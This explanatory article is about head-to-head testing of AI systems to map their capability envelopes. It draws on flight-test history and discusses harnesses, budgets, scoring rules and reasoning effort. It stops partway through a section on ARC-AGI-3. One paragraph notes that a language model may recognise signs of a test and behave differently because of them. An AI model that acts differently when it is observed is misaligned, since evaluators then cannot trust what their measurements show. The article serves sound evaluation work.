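# Head-to-head testing to find the real limits of AI systems

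## What a capability envelope is

A capability envelope is the range of tasks, conditions and budgets within which an artificial intelligence (AI) system performs to a stated standard. The term comes from aviation, where an aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and loads within which it can safely fly. Most published figures about AI systems come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and benchmark scores seldom show where a system's limits are. One way to look for those limits is head-to-head testing. Testers give two or more systems the same tasks under stated conditions so that they can compare the results directly, and make the tasks harder until each system fails.

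Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that read and write text as tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent is a language model working in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and chooses its next step.

### The system under test

A language model cannot fix a software bug by itself. Another program, called the harness or scaffold, has to give it the task and tools, run the commands it generates, return their output, select which earlier material stays in its context and end the run. The system under test is the combination of model, settings, harness, tools and budget. Settings include the randomness of the output and the reasoning effort, meaning how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The budget is the limit on tokens, time, money or attempts.

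A score belongs to that combination. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a practitioner's guide, expresses this as score = f(model, settings, harness, scoring), where changing any one term can change the result. Scoring, which covers who or what grades the answer and how many tries count, is part of the test rather than the system. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats an evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the harness and model together.

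Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that for long tasks and models of similar strength, it often matters more than the model. The paper cites Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software-engineering tasks, in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. The top six models in the standardized harness were within 4.9 points of each other. Zhang and colleagues then ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests. The barest harness had no retries or checks, while the fullest checked every step, watched for repeated loops and could roll back to an earlier state. Moving from the barest to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching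 models within one harness changed them by 2.5 to 5. A different model came first in each harness: GPT-5.4 in the barest (55.0%), Kimi K2.6 in the middle one (59.0%) and GLM-5.1 in the fullest (65.5%).

The design favours this outcome, because the experimenters picked models with nearly equal scores and very different harnesses. The rankings are also unreliable, since Kimi K2.6 led GPT-5.4 by only half a point, or one extra success over two runs of 100 tasks. The gain from the fuller harness is much less likely to be due to chance.

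Larger comparisons of ready-made harnesses found smaller effects on accuracy. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. For two of the models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of six comparisons between harnesses showed a significant difference in accuracy, and that was 1.7 points. Token use varied more, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test on investment-banking work, found a similar pattern, in which the harness had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time. These results are still consistent with the idea of a bundle. Under a generous budget, a less efficient harness only uses more tokens, but under a tight cap it would run out first, and the difference in token use would become a difference in score. Comparing two published agent scores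 therefore means comparing two systems, as *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out, and the gap may be due to either model or either harness.

### Capability, propensity and reliability

Capability is what a system can do, propensity is what it tends to do, and reliability is how often it succeeds when given the same task repeatedly. A low score can come from a lack of any of these, and each has a different remedy.

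Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference between capability and propensity a mathematical form. More capability never hurts, so the chance of success rises steadily with it:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the change from failure to success. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) climbs from 0 to 1, and the chance is one half where ability equals difficulty. With a propensity, both too little and too much can cause failure, so the curve has the shape of a hill:

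P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lowest and highest strengths acceptable for the task, and A scales the peak to 1. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 bet is best. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, though both may be able to calculate these averages. A coding agent's tendency to stop and ask permission is a similar propensity. An agent that asks too rarely overwrites files the user wanted to keep, and one that asks too often never finishes.

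In one set of experiments, estimates of propensity and capability together predicted success better than either alone. The questions were deliberately easy, so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency and not a lack of skill. It is still unclear how well the method carries over to long agent tasks.

The distinction matters most when the capability is dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for capability tests to establish what harm a system could do and propensity tests to judge how likely that harm is, and adds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. This is partly because a system can have a capability without displaying it in a test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence (having a capability) from performance (displaying it successfully). One genuine success proves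 that the system under test has the capability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a better prompt or a larger budget might have produced a success.

Anthropic recommends measuring reliability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If a system succeeds on 75% of attempts and the attempts are independent, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%.

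*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, to include whether an agent copes with reworded instructions, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. To measure consistency, they ran each task five times and scored it (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, while a task it solves in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Across 15 models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy climbed, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A weak system can therefore be highly reliable inside a small envelope. They used a single harness for each benchmark, so these results too apply to a particular combination of model and harness.

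### Drawing the boundary

The boundary of an envelope depends on the type of task, its difficulty, its length, the budget and the success rate the user requires. Length means the time a skilled person would need. It differs from difficulty, since converting a thousand files to a new format can take a day but very little thought, while an hour's work on a subtle timing bug may defeat most programmers.

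The table gives invented success rates for a hypothetical coding agent that fixes bugs of ordinary difficulty in Python projects with good automatic tests.

| Task length (skilled-human time) | 0.5 million tokens | 5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 91% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 74% | 85% |
| 16 hours | 2% | 28% | 61% |

If the user requires 80%, the envelope reaches one-hour tasks on 0.5 or 5 million tokens and four-hour tasks on 50 million. At 90%, none of these budgets is enough for four-hour tasks, and the smallest is enough only for 15-minute tasks. At 50%, the agent manages 16-hour tasks on the largest budget. Those are the longest tasks in the table, so it doesn't show where the envelope ends. Another kind of work, such as work on an old C program without tests, would need its own table, probably with lower figures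 throughout.

The average of the twelve cells is 70%, and nobody could work out the boundary from that number. The average also depends on the mix of tasks. At 5 million tokens, this agent would score 93.5% on a benchmark with seven 15-minute tasks for every two one-hour tasks and one four-hour task, but 51% on a benchmark split evenly between four-hour and 16-hour tasks. A rival with rates of 80, 75, 70 and 65% in the 5-million column would have the same average in that column as the first agent, 72.5%. The rival has no envelope for a user who requires 90%, but a user who accepts 60% could use it for 16-hour tasks, which the first agent fails more than two-thirds of the time.

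Testers already publish parts of such boundaries. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a series called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The series reports a time horizon, which is the length of task at which METR predicts an agent will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. This describes the boundary only in terms of task length, and only for software tasks.

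The token budget can move this edge a long way, because longer tasks need more tokens and a fixed budget cuts them off first. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, an attack exercise on a simulated network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested completed the exercise with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that none of them could complete it.

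The tasks in a test can also be too short to show a model's limit. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, using 2.5 million tokens, solved nearly all of the longest tasks in a set of narrower cyber tasks that ran up to 12 hours, so the set couldn't show how long a task either model could handle. A model may also fail because of something other than the ability being tested. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, an exercise about attacks on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before the equipment, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at industrial attacks.

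### Who needs which part of the edge

A buyer choosing a product needs the part of the envelope that covers their own tasks, at a price they will pay and a success rate high enough for the work. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists procurement among the decisions that evaluations should inform. Someone who wants the invented agent to close bug reports overnight, unchecked, should look for cells where pass^k is above 90%. A lower rate may do if a programmer reviews every change. Rabanser and colleagues similarly write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

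Some AI developers have made if-then commitments, promises to take a step such as pausing training if a system reaches a stated level of capability. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, argued in a 2025 call for proposals that such commitments need reliable upper bounds on what agents can do within available budgets. If the tasks in the table were cyberattacks, the 61% in the bottom right-hand cell would matter far more than the average to a regulator checking a danger threshold. Pass@k would also matter far more, since an attacker may need only one success. The relevant column depends on the attacker, because a lone amateur and a state agency differ in skill and money. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds that better prompts, tools and harnesses can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A regulator who ignores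 this elicitation gap, the distance between a tested score and the score better technique would have produced, may clear a system that is already over the threshold.

A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know both corners and the region between them where success gives way to failure, because customers will give the system tasks from that region. A new version can also score higher on average but fail at work that the old version did well, so Anthropic advises developers to keep running tasks that a system has mastered and to investigate any decline. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, suggests using average accuracy to summarize typical performance and worst-case figures to judge risk.

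### What a second system adds

A single system's score is hard to interpret; 61% on 16-hour tasks could be outstanding or mediocre. Testing a second system under the same conditions gives the tester a reference point and helps uncover faults in the test. Anthropic warns that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. If a rival solves that task fairly, the task is at least solvable, and the tester can check the first system's harness or settings. An exact tie can also indicate a fault. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a harness that carried out every critical step itself, so different models tied until they had to do those steps. A surprising gap can mislead too. Arize, a software vendor, recounts how an Anthropic engineer found a newer model well ahead of an older one, then read the transcripts and saw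 that the newer model habitually limited the size of its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After he repaired the defect, much of the lead disappeared.

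## How flight testers find the limits of an aircraft

### The envelope and the build-up approach

Engineers measure the load in a flight envelope by the load factor, which is the lift from the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. Pilots state it in Gs, and it is 1 G in steady level flight. It rises in a turn because the wings also have to pull the aircraft sideways. In a 6 G turn, they carry six times the aircraft's weight.

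The limits at one altitude fit on a V-n diagram, with speed along the bottom and load factor up the side. At low speed the limit is the stall, where air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and lift collapses. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the highest load factor the wing can produce is

n = (V/Vₛ)²

where V is the aircraft's speed and Vₛ its stalling speed in level flight. At twice the stalling speed a pilot can pull 4 G, and at three times 9 G if the airframe is strong enough. The strength of the airframe sets the top edge of the diagram. The right-hand edge is the highest safe speed, which may depend on air pressure, heat, vibration or loss of control. These edges move with altitude and with the aircraft's load. The MiG-21F-13, a Soviet fighter, had a limit of 8 G with nothing hanging under it and 6 G with missiles or a fuel tank.

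Test pilots use a build-up approach, moving gradually toward an aircraft's predicted limits, because a wrong prediction there could kill them. Engineers first use calculations, wind tunnels or simulators to predict how the aircraft will behave at a series of test points. The pilot flies a point well inside the predicted limit, and the engineers compare their measurements with the prediction. If the two agree, the pilot flies a point slightly closer to the limit. If they disagree, the team stops and finds out why, even if the aircraft seemed to fly well.

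Flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear off a wing, is a typical case. Engineers shake the wing in flight and measure the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away. Flutter begins when damping reaches zero. In a made-up example, they predict damping of 6% at 450 knots, 5% at 500 and 4% at 550, but measure 6%, 5% and 2.5%. The team stops there, even though the flight at 550 knots was safe, because damping has started to fall much faster than predicted and another 50 knots could reduce it to zero. A pilot who checked only whether each flight was safe would have continued to 600.

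Engineers can also predict how fast a fighter will gain speed or height. They add its altitude h to the height it could gain by trading away all its speed:

E = h + V²/2g

Here V is true speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. The rate at which the aircraft can raise E is its specific excess power, P, which depends on thrust T, drag D and weight W:

P = V(T − D)/W = dh/dt + (V/g)(dV/dt)

The pilot can use P to climb or accelerate, while hard turning reduces it by raising drag. For example, an F-105 fighter-bomber flying level at 15,000 feet, with an average P of 300 feet per second and an average speed of 854 feet per second, speeds up by 32.2 × 300/854, or about 11.3 feet per second, every second. It should therefore take 27 seconds to go from 706 to 1,010 feet per second. Analysts plotted such results on energy charts, which let them compare two fighters before either had taken off.

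### Testing a borrowed MiG-21

In August 1966 an Iraqi pilot, Munir Radfa, defected to Israel in a MiG-21. Israel lent the jet to the United States in January 1968 and began receiving American F-4 fighters in exchange, according to the National Archives' *Throw a Nickel on the Grass and Have a Doughnut*, an article on a film about the tests. American crews were facing MiG-21s over North Vietnam at the time. The project was code-named Have Doughnut, and its declassified results are in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Have Doughnut-Tactical* (1969).

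Pilots flew the MiG 102 times between 8 February and 30 March 1968. The US Air Force's tactical evaluation used 35 of those flights, and the Navy's trials, performance measurements and other work used the rest. The testers wanted to know what the MiG could do as a fighter and in ground attack, and where its limits were. They also wanted to check whether the manoeuvres in American manuals worked against it, and to develop better ones if they didn't.

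The testers had one MiG and no spare tyres or brakes, so they towed it to the runway to save wear. Since any flight could be its last, they began with the most urgent comparisons, against the F-4 and F-105 at low and medium altitude. Next they measured its performance precisely, and then they flew more combat trials with other American types. Pilots built up gradually from handling, weapons systems and mild manoeuvres to moderate one-on-one combat, and then flew the MiG against two and four opponents at maximum performance. A chase aircraft accompanied every test flight, and the rules on when to break off an attack allowed no exceptions.

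To compare acceleration, the pilots flew the MiG and an American aircraft side by side at the same height and a steady speed. Both then went to full power at the same time, with or without the afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust. For a zoom, a steep climb that trades speed for height, they started in the same way, pulled up smoothly to an agreed angle and held it even if one aircraft drew ahead. The run ended when the MiG slowed to a preset speed.

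These figures come from one flight on 18 February. Speeds in knots are airspeed indicator readings, which are lower than true speed at high altitude. Mach 1 is the speed of sound.

| Run | F-4D | MiG-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Level acceleration from 300 to 450 knots at 10,000 feet, no afterburner | 38 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Zoom from 15,000 feet and Mach 0.8, with afterburner | 32,000 feet, still at 300 knots | 28,000 feet, still at 270 knots |
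| Zoom from 10,000 feet and Mach 0.9, no afterburner | 21,500 feet, still at 320 knots | 19,500 feet, still at 300 knots |
| Hardest possible full circle at 35,000 feet | 6 G at first, 300 knots at the end | 5.6 G at first, 230 knots at the end |

The F-4's lead was not due to a lighter load. On this flight it carried weapon pylons, while the MiG had only an empty pylon under its body. On other flights the testers changed the loads, and in one afterburner zoom an F-4 with four missiles still climbed 1,500 to 2,000 feet higher than a MiG with none.

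Combat trials also began from a script. The planners set in advance the speeds and heights of both aircraft, the angle of attack and the order of manoeuvres. The first scripts copied the fast single pass from behind that MiG-21s were making over Vietnam, and later scripts varied it. A radio call ended the engagement when it became unsafe or deadlocked, when one side had a decisive advantage, or when the testers had the data they needed. A simulated kill counted only if everyone involved agreed on it.

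Even with a script, the pilot could change the result. In two consecutive runs, an F-4 dived from 25,000 feet at a MiG flying at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.9. In the first, the F-4 pilot controlled his speed with the afterburner and speed brakes and stayed behind the MiG at 6.8 G. In the second, he didn't reduce power and flew past the MiG. The planners had picked pilots with proven skill and combat experience in Southeast Asia, which reduced this variation but couldn't remove it.

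With more aircraft in the air, much depended on which pilots saw their opponents. Four F-4s flew head-on towards the MiG for about 30 miles without finding it on radar. The MiG pilot saw them first, made a gun attack on one and tracked a second before the other pair got behind him. When they repeated the test, he never saw the F-4s, and they closed to gun range.

The testers recorded each flight in several ways, partly because a pilot in a hard turn can't take careful notes. They put film cameras in the MiG's cockpit, the other aircraft and the chase aircraft, and voice recorders in all of them. The MiG carried a ten-channel instrument recorder for the performance measurements, and the testers installed an American airspeed indicator, Machmeter and altimeter. Pilots filled in data cards during or straight after each flight. They also completed cockpit questionnaires twice, once with little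 experience of the MiG and again with a lot, so that the testers would not mistake unfamiliarity for bad design.

### What the MiG could and could not do

The most useful limit was at low altitude. Below 15,000 feet, the MiG had a practical limit of 595 knots or Mach 0.98, whichever came first, because beyond it the airframe shook so hard that the pilot could no longer read the instruments. The plane became gradually harder to fly as it approached this limit. Above about 510 knots, the control stick became so heavy that the pilot couldn't raise the nose quickly. The shaking usually started between Mach 0.92 and 0.98, first as a buzz in the rudder bars, and stopped when he slowed down. The F-4 and F-105 could both fly faster than the MiG's limit, so their pilots could escape by diving below 15,000 feet and accelerating.

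The MiG could fight effectively in a much smaller range of conditions than it could fly in. The airframe could take 8 G. The gunsight calculated how far ahead of a moving target to aim, but above 3 G its aiming mark drifted off the bottom of the glass. Pilots could lock the sight and aim without the calculation, and one reported that the aircraft felt solid while he tracked a target this way at 6 G. The gun held 60 rounds, enough for about four seconds of fire. The seat and narrow canopy also hid a 50-degree cone behind the aircraft, and several of the MiG's simulated losses began when its pilot lost sight of an opponent.

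In a turning fight the MiG had the advantage over the F-4. At any given speed it could pull more G for a moment, up to its structural limit. It also lost speed faster, and F-4s finished half-circles about 70 knots faster on average under comparable conditions. That loss of speed had a benefit in close combat, because the radius of a level turn is

r = V²/(g√(n² − 1))

At 5 G, an aircraft at a true speed of 400 knots turns in a radius of about 2,900 feet, and one at 300 knots in about 1,600 feet. A slower MiG could therefore turn inside a faster opponent, and at low speed it could pull more G than an F-4. After turning, it had less speed left for climbing or escaping. The Defense Intelligence Agency advised F-4 crews to avoid long turning fights, stay above 450 knots, bring the fight below 15,000 feet and attack from the MiG's blind cone.

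The winner could change with altitude. At 30,000 feet and Mach 1.2, the MiG maneuvered into position for a gun kill on an F-4E. In a similar encounter at 15,000 feet and 550 knots, the F-4E won because the MiG pilot never saw it come around behind him.

The energy charts overstated the MiG's performance. In subsonic turns limited by thrust, it could hold about a quarter of a G less than the charts showed. The error in the zoom was more serious because it put the wrong aircraft ahead. The available data favoured the MiG, especially from 20,000 feet upwards, but in the side-by-side runs the F-4 did better in subsonic zooms ending as high as 35,000 feet. Without those runs, American crews might have avoided vertical manoeuvres that worked in their favour. Testing one aircraft can't show, however, whether every MiG-21 fell short to the same degree.

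Results for some of the other opponents come from very little flying. The F-5, a small American fighter, fought the MiG on only one flight, which isn't enough to settle which aircraft accelerates better. The detailed results list the F-5 as better at 15,000 feet, with and without afterburner, but the summary lists the two as equal without afterburner and the MiG as slightly better with it.

Combat over Vietnam provides a partial check on the tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Have Doughnut* (2010) quotes the North Vietnamese ace Luu Huy Chao, who said that his side had to force the faster American fighters to turn, which agrees with the tests. But the magazine reports that in 80% of North Vietnamese air kills the victims didn't know they were under attack, whereas the crews in Nevada had heard a detailed briefing. The tests were better at showing what each aircraft could do in a fight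 than how the fight would begin. According to the National Archives, pilots elsewhere often didn't use the MiG-21's full potential. It is hard to credit the project with much of the later American success, since it mostly confirmed tactics already in the manuals.

### Using a stand-in

Three years earlier, subsonic MiG-15s and MiG-17s were fighting supersonic American jets over Vietnam, and the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School wanted to know how its pilots should respond. American testers had no MiG to fly, so in April and May 1965 the school flew the F-100, F-104, F-105 and F-4C against the F-86H, an older American fighter that it considered comparable to those MiGs.

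Using a stand-in made testing easy. In two weeks, five F-86Hs flew 63 of the 124 sorties. The crews flew prearranged manoeuvres, including some they expected to fail, to see how each one failed. The F-86H scored eight kills in thirteen gun attacks on the F-104. Hard turns didn't save the F-104, but it escaped five times by diving at low G and full power. The school concluded that pilots should use their speed and refuse to turn with the slower fighter. To counter any bias among the project officers, it also printed the comments of the visiting team leaders, who sometimes disagreed with its conclusions.

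These results were a less certain guide to fighting a real MiG. Nobody had energy charts for the F-86H, which stood in for the MiG-17, so the testers compared its measured turns with calculated values for the MiG. At 35,000 feet and Mach 0.92, the F-86H held between 1.1 and 1.75 G, while the calculated figure for a MiG-17 using its afterburner was 2.8 G. An American pilot who only just out-turned the F-86H might well have lost to a real MiG. The measurements were also rough, because pilots read a cockpit meter and wrote the figures down by hand. Readings for nominally the same F-86H turn at 15,000 feet and Mach 0.92 ranged from 1.3 to 3.0 G.

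At high speed the F-86H, the stand-in for the MiG-17, tended to roll to the right, which made it hard for its pilot to follow a target to the left. The F-104 team therefore advised pilots to escape to the left, but the tests gave no reason to think that a MiG-17 had the same fault.

The school warned that escape by acceleration might not work against the supersonic MiG-21. Testers needed a real MiG-21 to learn that severe shaking below 15,000 feet took away most of its speed advantage. The 1965 crews had also stayed at least 10,000 feet above the ground, so results for much of the low-altitude region were predictions. Have Doughnut's testers later recommended the F-5 as a training substitute for the MiG-21. They had at least flown the two together and found them similar in size and, up to about Mach 1.2, in turning, though this was again based on one flight.

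### How the rules change the winner

A later pair of tests used the F-5E, a newer version of that fighter, as the enemy. The Air Combat Evaluation and Air Intercept Missile Evaluation (ACEVAL/AIMVAL) ran at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada from 1974 to 1978. The F-5E was cheap and simple, but in the tests it often destroyed the Air Force's F-15 and the Navy's F-14, which were large, expensive fighters with long-range radar.

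Much of this was due to the rules of engagement, which required pilots to identify a target by eye before firing. An F-15 could detect an F-5E on radar from far away but had to come close before shooting, so it lost much of the advantage of its radar. The F-15 also had to keep its radar on the target until its Sparrow missile hit. The F-5E carried a heat-seeking missile that could hit an opponent from any direction and guided itself after launch. Its pilot could therefore fire back while the Sparrow was still in flight, and both aircraft would be lost.

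The rule was realistic, since American crews had often worked under a similar one in Vietnam. The result was sound for fights in which pilots must see the enemy before firing, but it provided little evidence about fights in which they may shoot at a radar contact. The test also exposed a weakness that a more permissive one could have hidden, which led to the requirement for a radar missile that could guide itself. In both evaluations, the pilots' awareness of where everyone was and what they could hit affected the outcome more than any other factor.

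In 1978 and 1979, the Army and Air Force ran an experiment called J-CATCH (Joint Countering Attack Helicopter). It began in a simulator, moved on to helicopters fighting each other, and then put helicopters against jets, including the F-4 and F-15. Over two weeks of close-range fighting, the helicopters scored about five kills for each helicopter lost, though most people involved had expected the jets to win easily. The helicopters could turn to face an attacker very quickly, and many jet pilots learned only after landing that they had been "shot".

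The J-CATCH exercise between helicopters and jets led to arguments over the score. In the second week the helicopter pilots announced each shot by radio, as Air Force practice required, and their advantage grew, so the first week's count had probably missed some of their kills. The exercise left out attacks from beyond visual range, so it did not show that helicopters beat jets in general. In a breakdown of uncertain origin, F-15s with Sparrow missiles won 2.9 to 1, while F-4s with only guns lost. The practical advice was for jets to stay at a distance and use missiles. The helicopters were the weaker machines, but they had won in the part of the envelope that suited them, with crews who knew how to keep the fight there.

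### What carries over to AI

Testers of AI systems can copy most of this procedure. Before giving an agent four-hour tasks, they can write down the success rate they expect from its results on shorter ones. If they expect 74% and measure 40%, they should read the records of the failed runs before moving on to 16-hour tasks, because a broken tool could cause the same drop as a real limit. They can also start two agents from the same point, as Have Doughnut's pilots did with aircraft, and repeat the comparison at several task lengths and budgets.

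Restrictions on what an agent may use correspond directly to rules of engagement. A ban on web search can put a system that relies on looking things up behind one that remembers more, just as the rule on visual identification held back the F-15. The harness is another such condition. AI tests also commonly use stand-ins, such as a simulated company network in place of a real one. An attack that works only because of a flaw in the simulation is like the advice to break left from an F-86H.

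Lift, drag and thrust follow known laws, so engineers can calculate an aircraft's performance at points nobody has flown. Even the charts that overstated the MiG-21's performance were off by only a quarter of a G in sustained turns. No comparable theory lets anyone calculate from a language model's design whether it will repair a particular program. Testers can fit a curve to past results, such as success rate against task length, but the curve may not hold for tasks unlike the ones they chose.

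Pilots also get some warning before they reach most aircraft limits. The MiG's pilot felt the rudder bars buzz before the shaking became severe, and small changes in speed produced fairly small changes in the aircraft's behaviour. But there are exceptions, such as an F-105 in the 1965 tests that suddenly rolled over twice when its pilot reversed a hard turn at low speed. Abrupt changes are harder to rule out with language models. Rewording an instruction may turn a success into a failure, and the agent may report that it has finished just as confidently when it has failed. Success at two neighbouring test points is therefore weaker evidence of success between them than it would be for an aircraft, so testers need more points and repeated runs.

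AI testers can usually take larger steps than flight testers. Flight testers take small steps because a mistake can destroy the aircraft and kill its crew, and the Have Doughnut programme had only one MiG. AI testers can run thousands of copies of a model, and failing a coding task in a sealed test environment does little harm. They can begin with tasks that are far too hard for the model and work back towards its limit, which no test pilot could do. A gradual build-up is still sensible where success could be dangerous, for example when an agent practises cyberattacks and might reach a real network.

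The MiG-21 also could not detect that Americans were testing it. Its pilot knew, but the planners could choose another pilot, explain what they wanted and check his account against the instruments. A language model may recognise signs of a test in its instructions and behave differently because of them. Its skill and its response to being tested come from the same trained network, so the tester can't replace one and keep the other to find out which caused a low score.

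## Making the conditions of a comparison equal

Flight testers could give an F-4 and a MiG-21 an equal start by flying them side by side at the same height and speed. Comparing two AI systems equally means matching more conditions, and published results often omit most of them. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, warns that readers can't directly compare the scores developers report for their own models, because the choice of tasks, the prompts and much else differ.

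### What to fix or report

A tester should hold each of these conditions constant or report how it differed.

| Condition | What to record | How a difference can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version and test date | The provider may have changed the model behind a product name |
| Reasoning effort | The setting, and the tokens it used | One model gets far longer to work on each problem |
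| Harness | Name, version and handling of context | One system keeps its earlier reasoning and the other loses it |
| Tools | Web search, code execution, file access | One system can look up what the other must remember |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time, money or moves, and actual use | A tight cap stops the less economical system first |
| Attempts | Number of runs and how the tester combined them | One system's best of five faces the other's only try |
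| Scoring rule | What earns credit, and who grades | The rule may reward caution in one test and speed in another |
| Prior exposure | Whether developers could have seen the tasks or close copies | One system has practised and the other hasn't |

Reasoning effort is easy to overlook because changing it doesn't change the model's name. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. According to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23 points between its low and max effort settings, while its cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. It led the index with a score of 58. If that score came at max effort, it would score about 35 at low effort, a point below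 Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company.

The spread also depends on the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score varied by 20 points across its effort settings on the previous version of the index and by 29 on version 5. On an earlier test of professional work, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5's effort settings spanned 407 points of Elo, a rating scale from chess, and that the model used about eight times as many output tokens at max as at low. By the usual chess formula, the best-rated setting would beat the worst-rated one in about 91% of comparisons.

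Equal budgets are hard to define. Artificial Analysis lists identical conditions among its principles, but it lets each reasoning model write as many tokens as its developer permits, so token limits differ between models. Setting equal spending instead changes which systems belong in the comparison. A buyer with about a dollar per task would compare Opus 5.5 at low effort with GPT-6.1 Terra, which cost $0.96 and was among the ten highest-scoring models. Opus 5.5's winning score would be irrelevant to that buyer if achieving it cost ten times as much.

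A retry doesn't always count as another attempt. Artificial Analysis resends a question up to 30 times if the connection to the model fails, which doesn't give the model a second chance at a question it has already answered. It runs each test in the index one, three or five times and averages the results.

The scoring rule can reverse a ranking even when the systems do exactly the same things. In AutomationBench-AA, one of the nine tests, agents carry out tasks in simulated business software. An agent earns credit for each objective it completes but gets zero for the whole task if it breaks a guardrail, a condition it was supposed to leave intact. Suppose one agent completes all ten objectives but breaks a guardrail by emailing a customer, while another completes three and breaks none. The second agent wins 30% to 0%, but it would lose 100% to 30% if the rule counted only objectives.

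Graders can also favour one side, especially when the grader is a language model. For AA-Briefcase, a test built around multi-week business projects, Artificial Analysis draws its judges from panels of models made by three developers, to reduce bias towards any one model family. The same judge grades a given pass-or-fail check for every system.

### A common harness or the best one for each

Testers can compare models by running them all in the same harness (a common-harness design), or compare complete systems by running each model in the best harness available for it (a best-harness design). A company choosing a model to build into its own software needs something close to the common-harness result, while a programmer choosing between two finished coding products needs the best-harness result.

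Artificial Analysis tests models in a shared harness for AA-Briefcase and inside coding products for its Coding Agent Index. In AA-Briefcase, every model works in Stirrup, the company's own open-source harness, with up to 500 turns per task, one tool for running code and no internet access. In the July Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex first with a score of 80, ahead of Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code with 77 and Grok 4.5 in Grok Build with 76. Some of Sol's three-point lead over Fable 5 may have come from Codex rather than the model. The effort settings also differed, with Sol and Fable 5 at max and Grok 4.5 at high.

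Testers also can't be sure which harness is best, because nobody has tried them all. In practice, the "best" harness is usually the developer's own product or the strongest one the tester could find. A low score in a best-harness test may only mean that nobody has yet built a good harness for that model.

Sometimes the choice of harness hardly matters. On LibraryDesignBench, which tests how well agents design software libraries for other agents to use, Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 45.1% in a simple harness called mini-SWE and 44.1% in Codex. But on ARC-AGI-3, the same model's score depended heavily on the harness.

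### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player presses a key or clicks a cell, sees what changes and moves again, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that ten members of the public tried each game and that the designers considered only games that at least two of them finished.

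The score measures how few moves a player needs. If a typical successful human finishes a level in h moves and the agent takes a moves, the agent earns

S = (h/a)²

for that level, with a cap on the bonus for beating the human. Taking twice as many moves earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so an agent that matches the human on four levels and fails the last gets 10/15, or 66.7%. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that a system finished 62.7% of the games. Thinking uses no moves, but the tester stops an agent that takes more than five times the human number on a level.

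ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but not the hidden reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed. It keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and manages long games by compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary.

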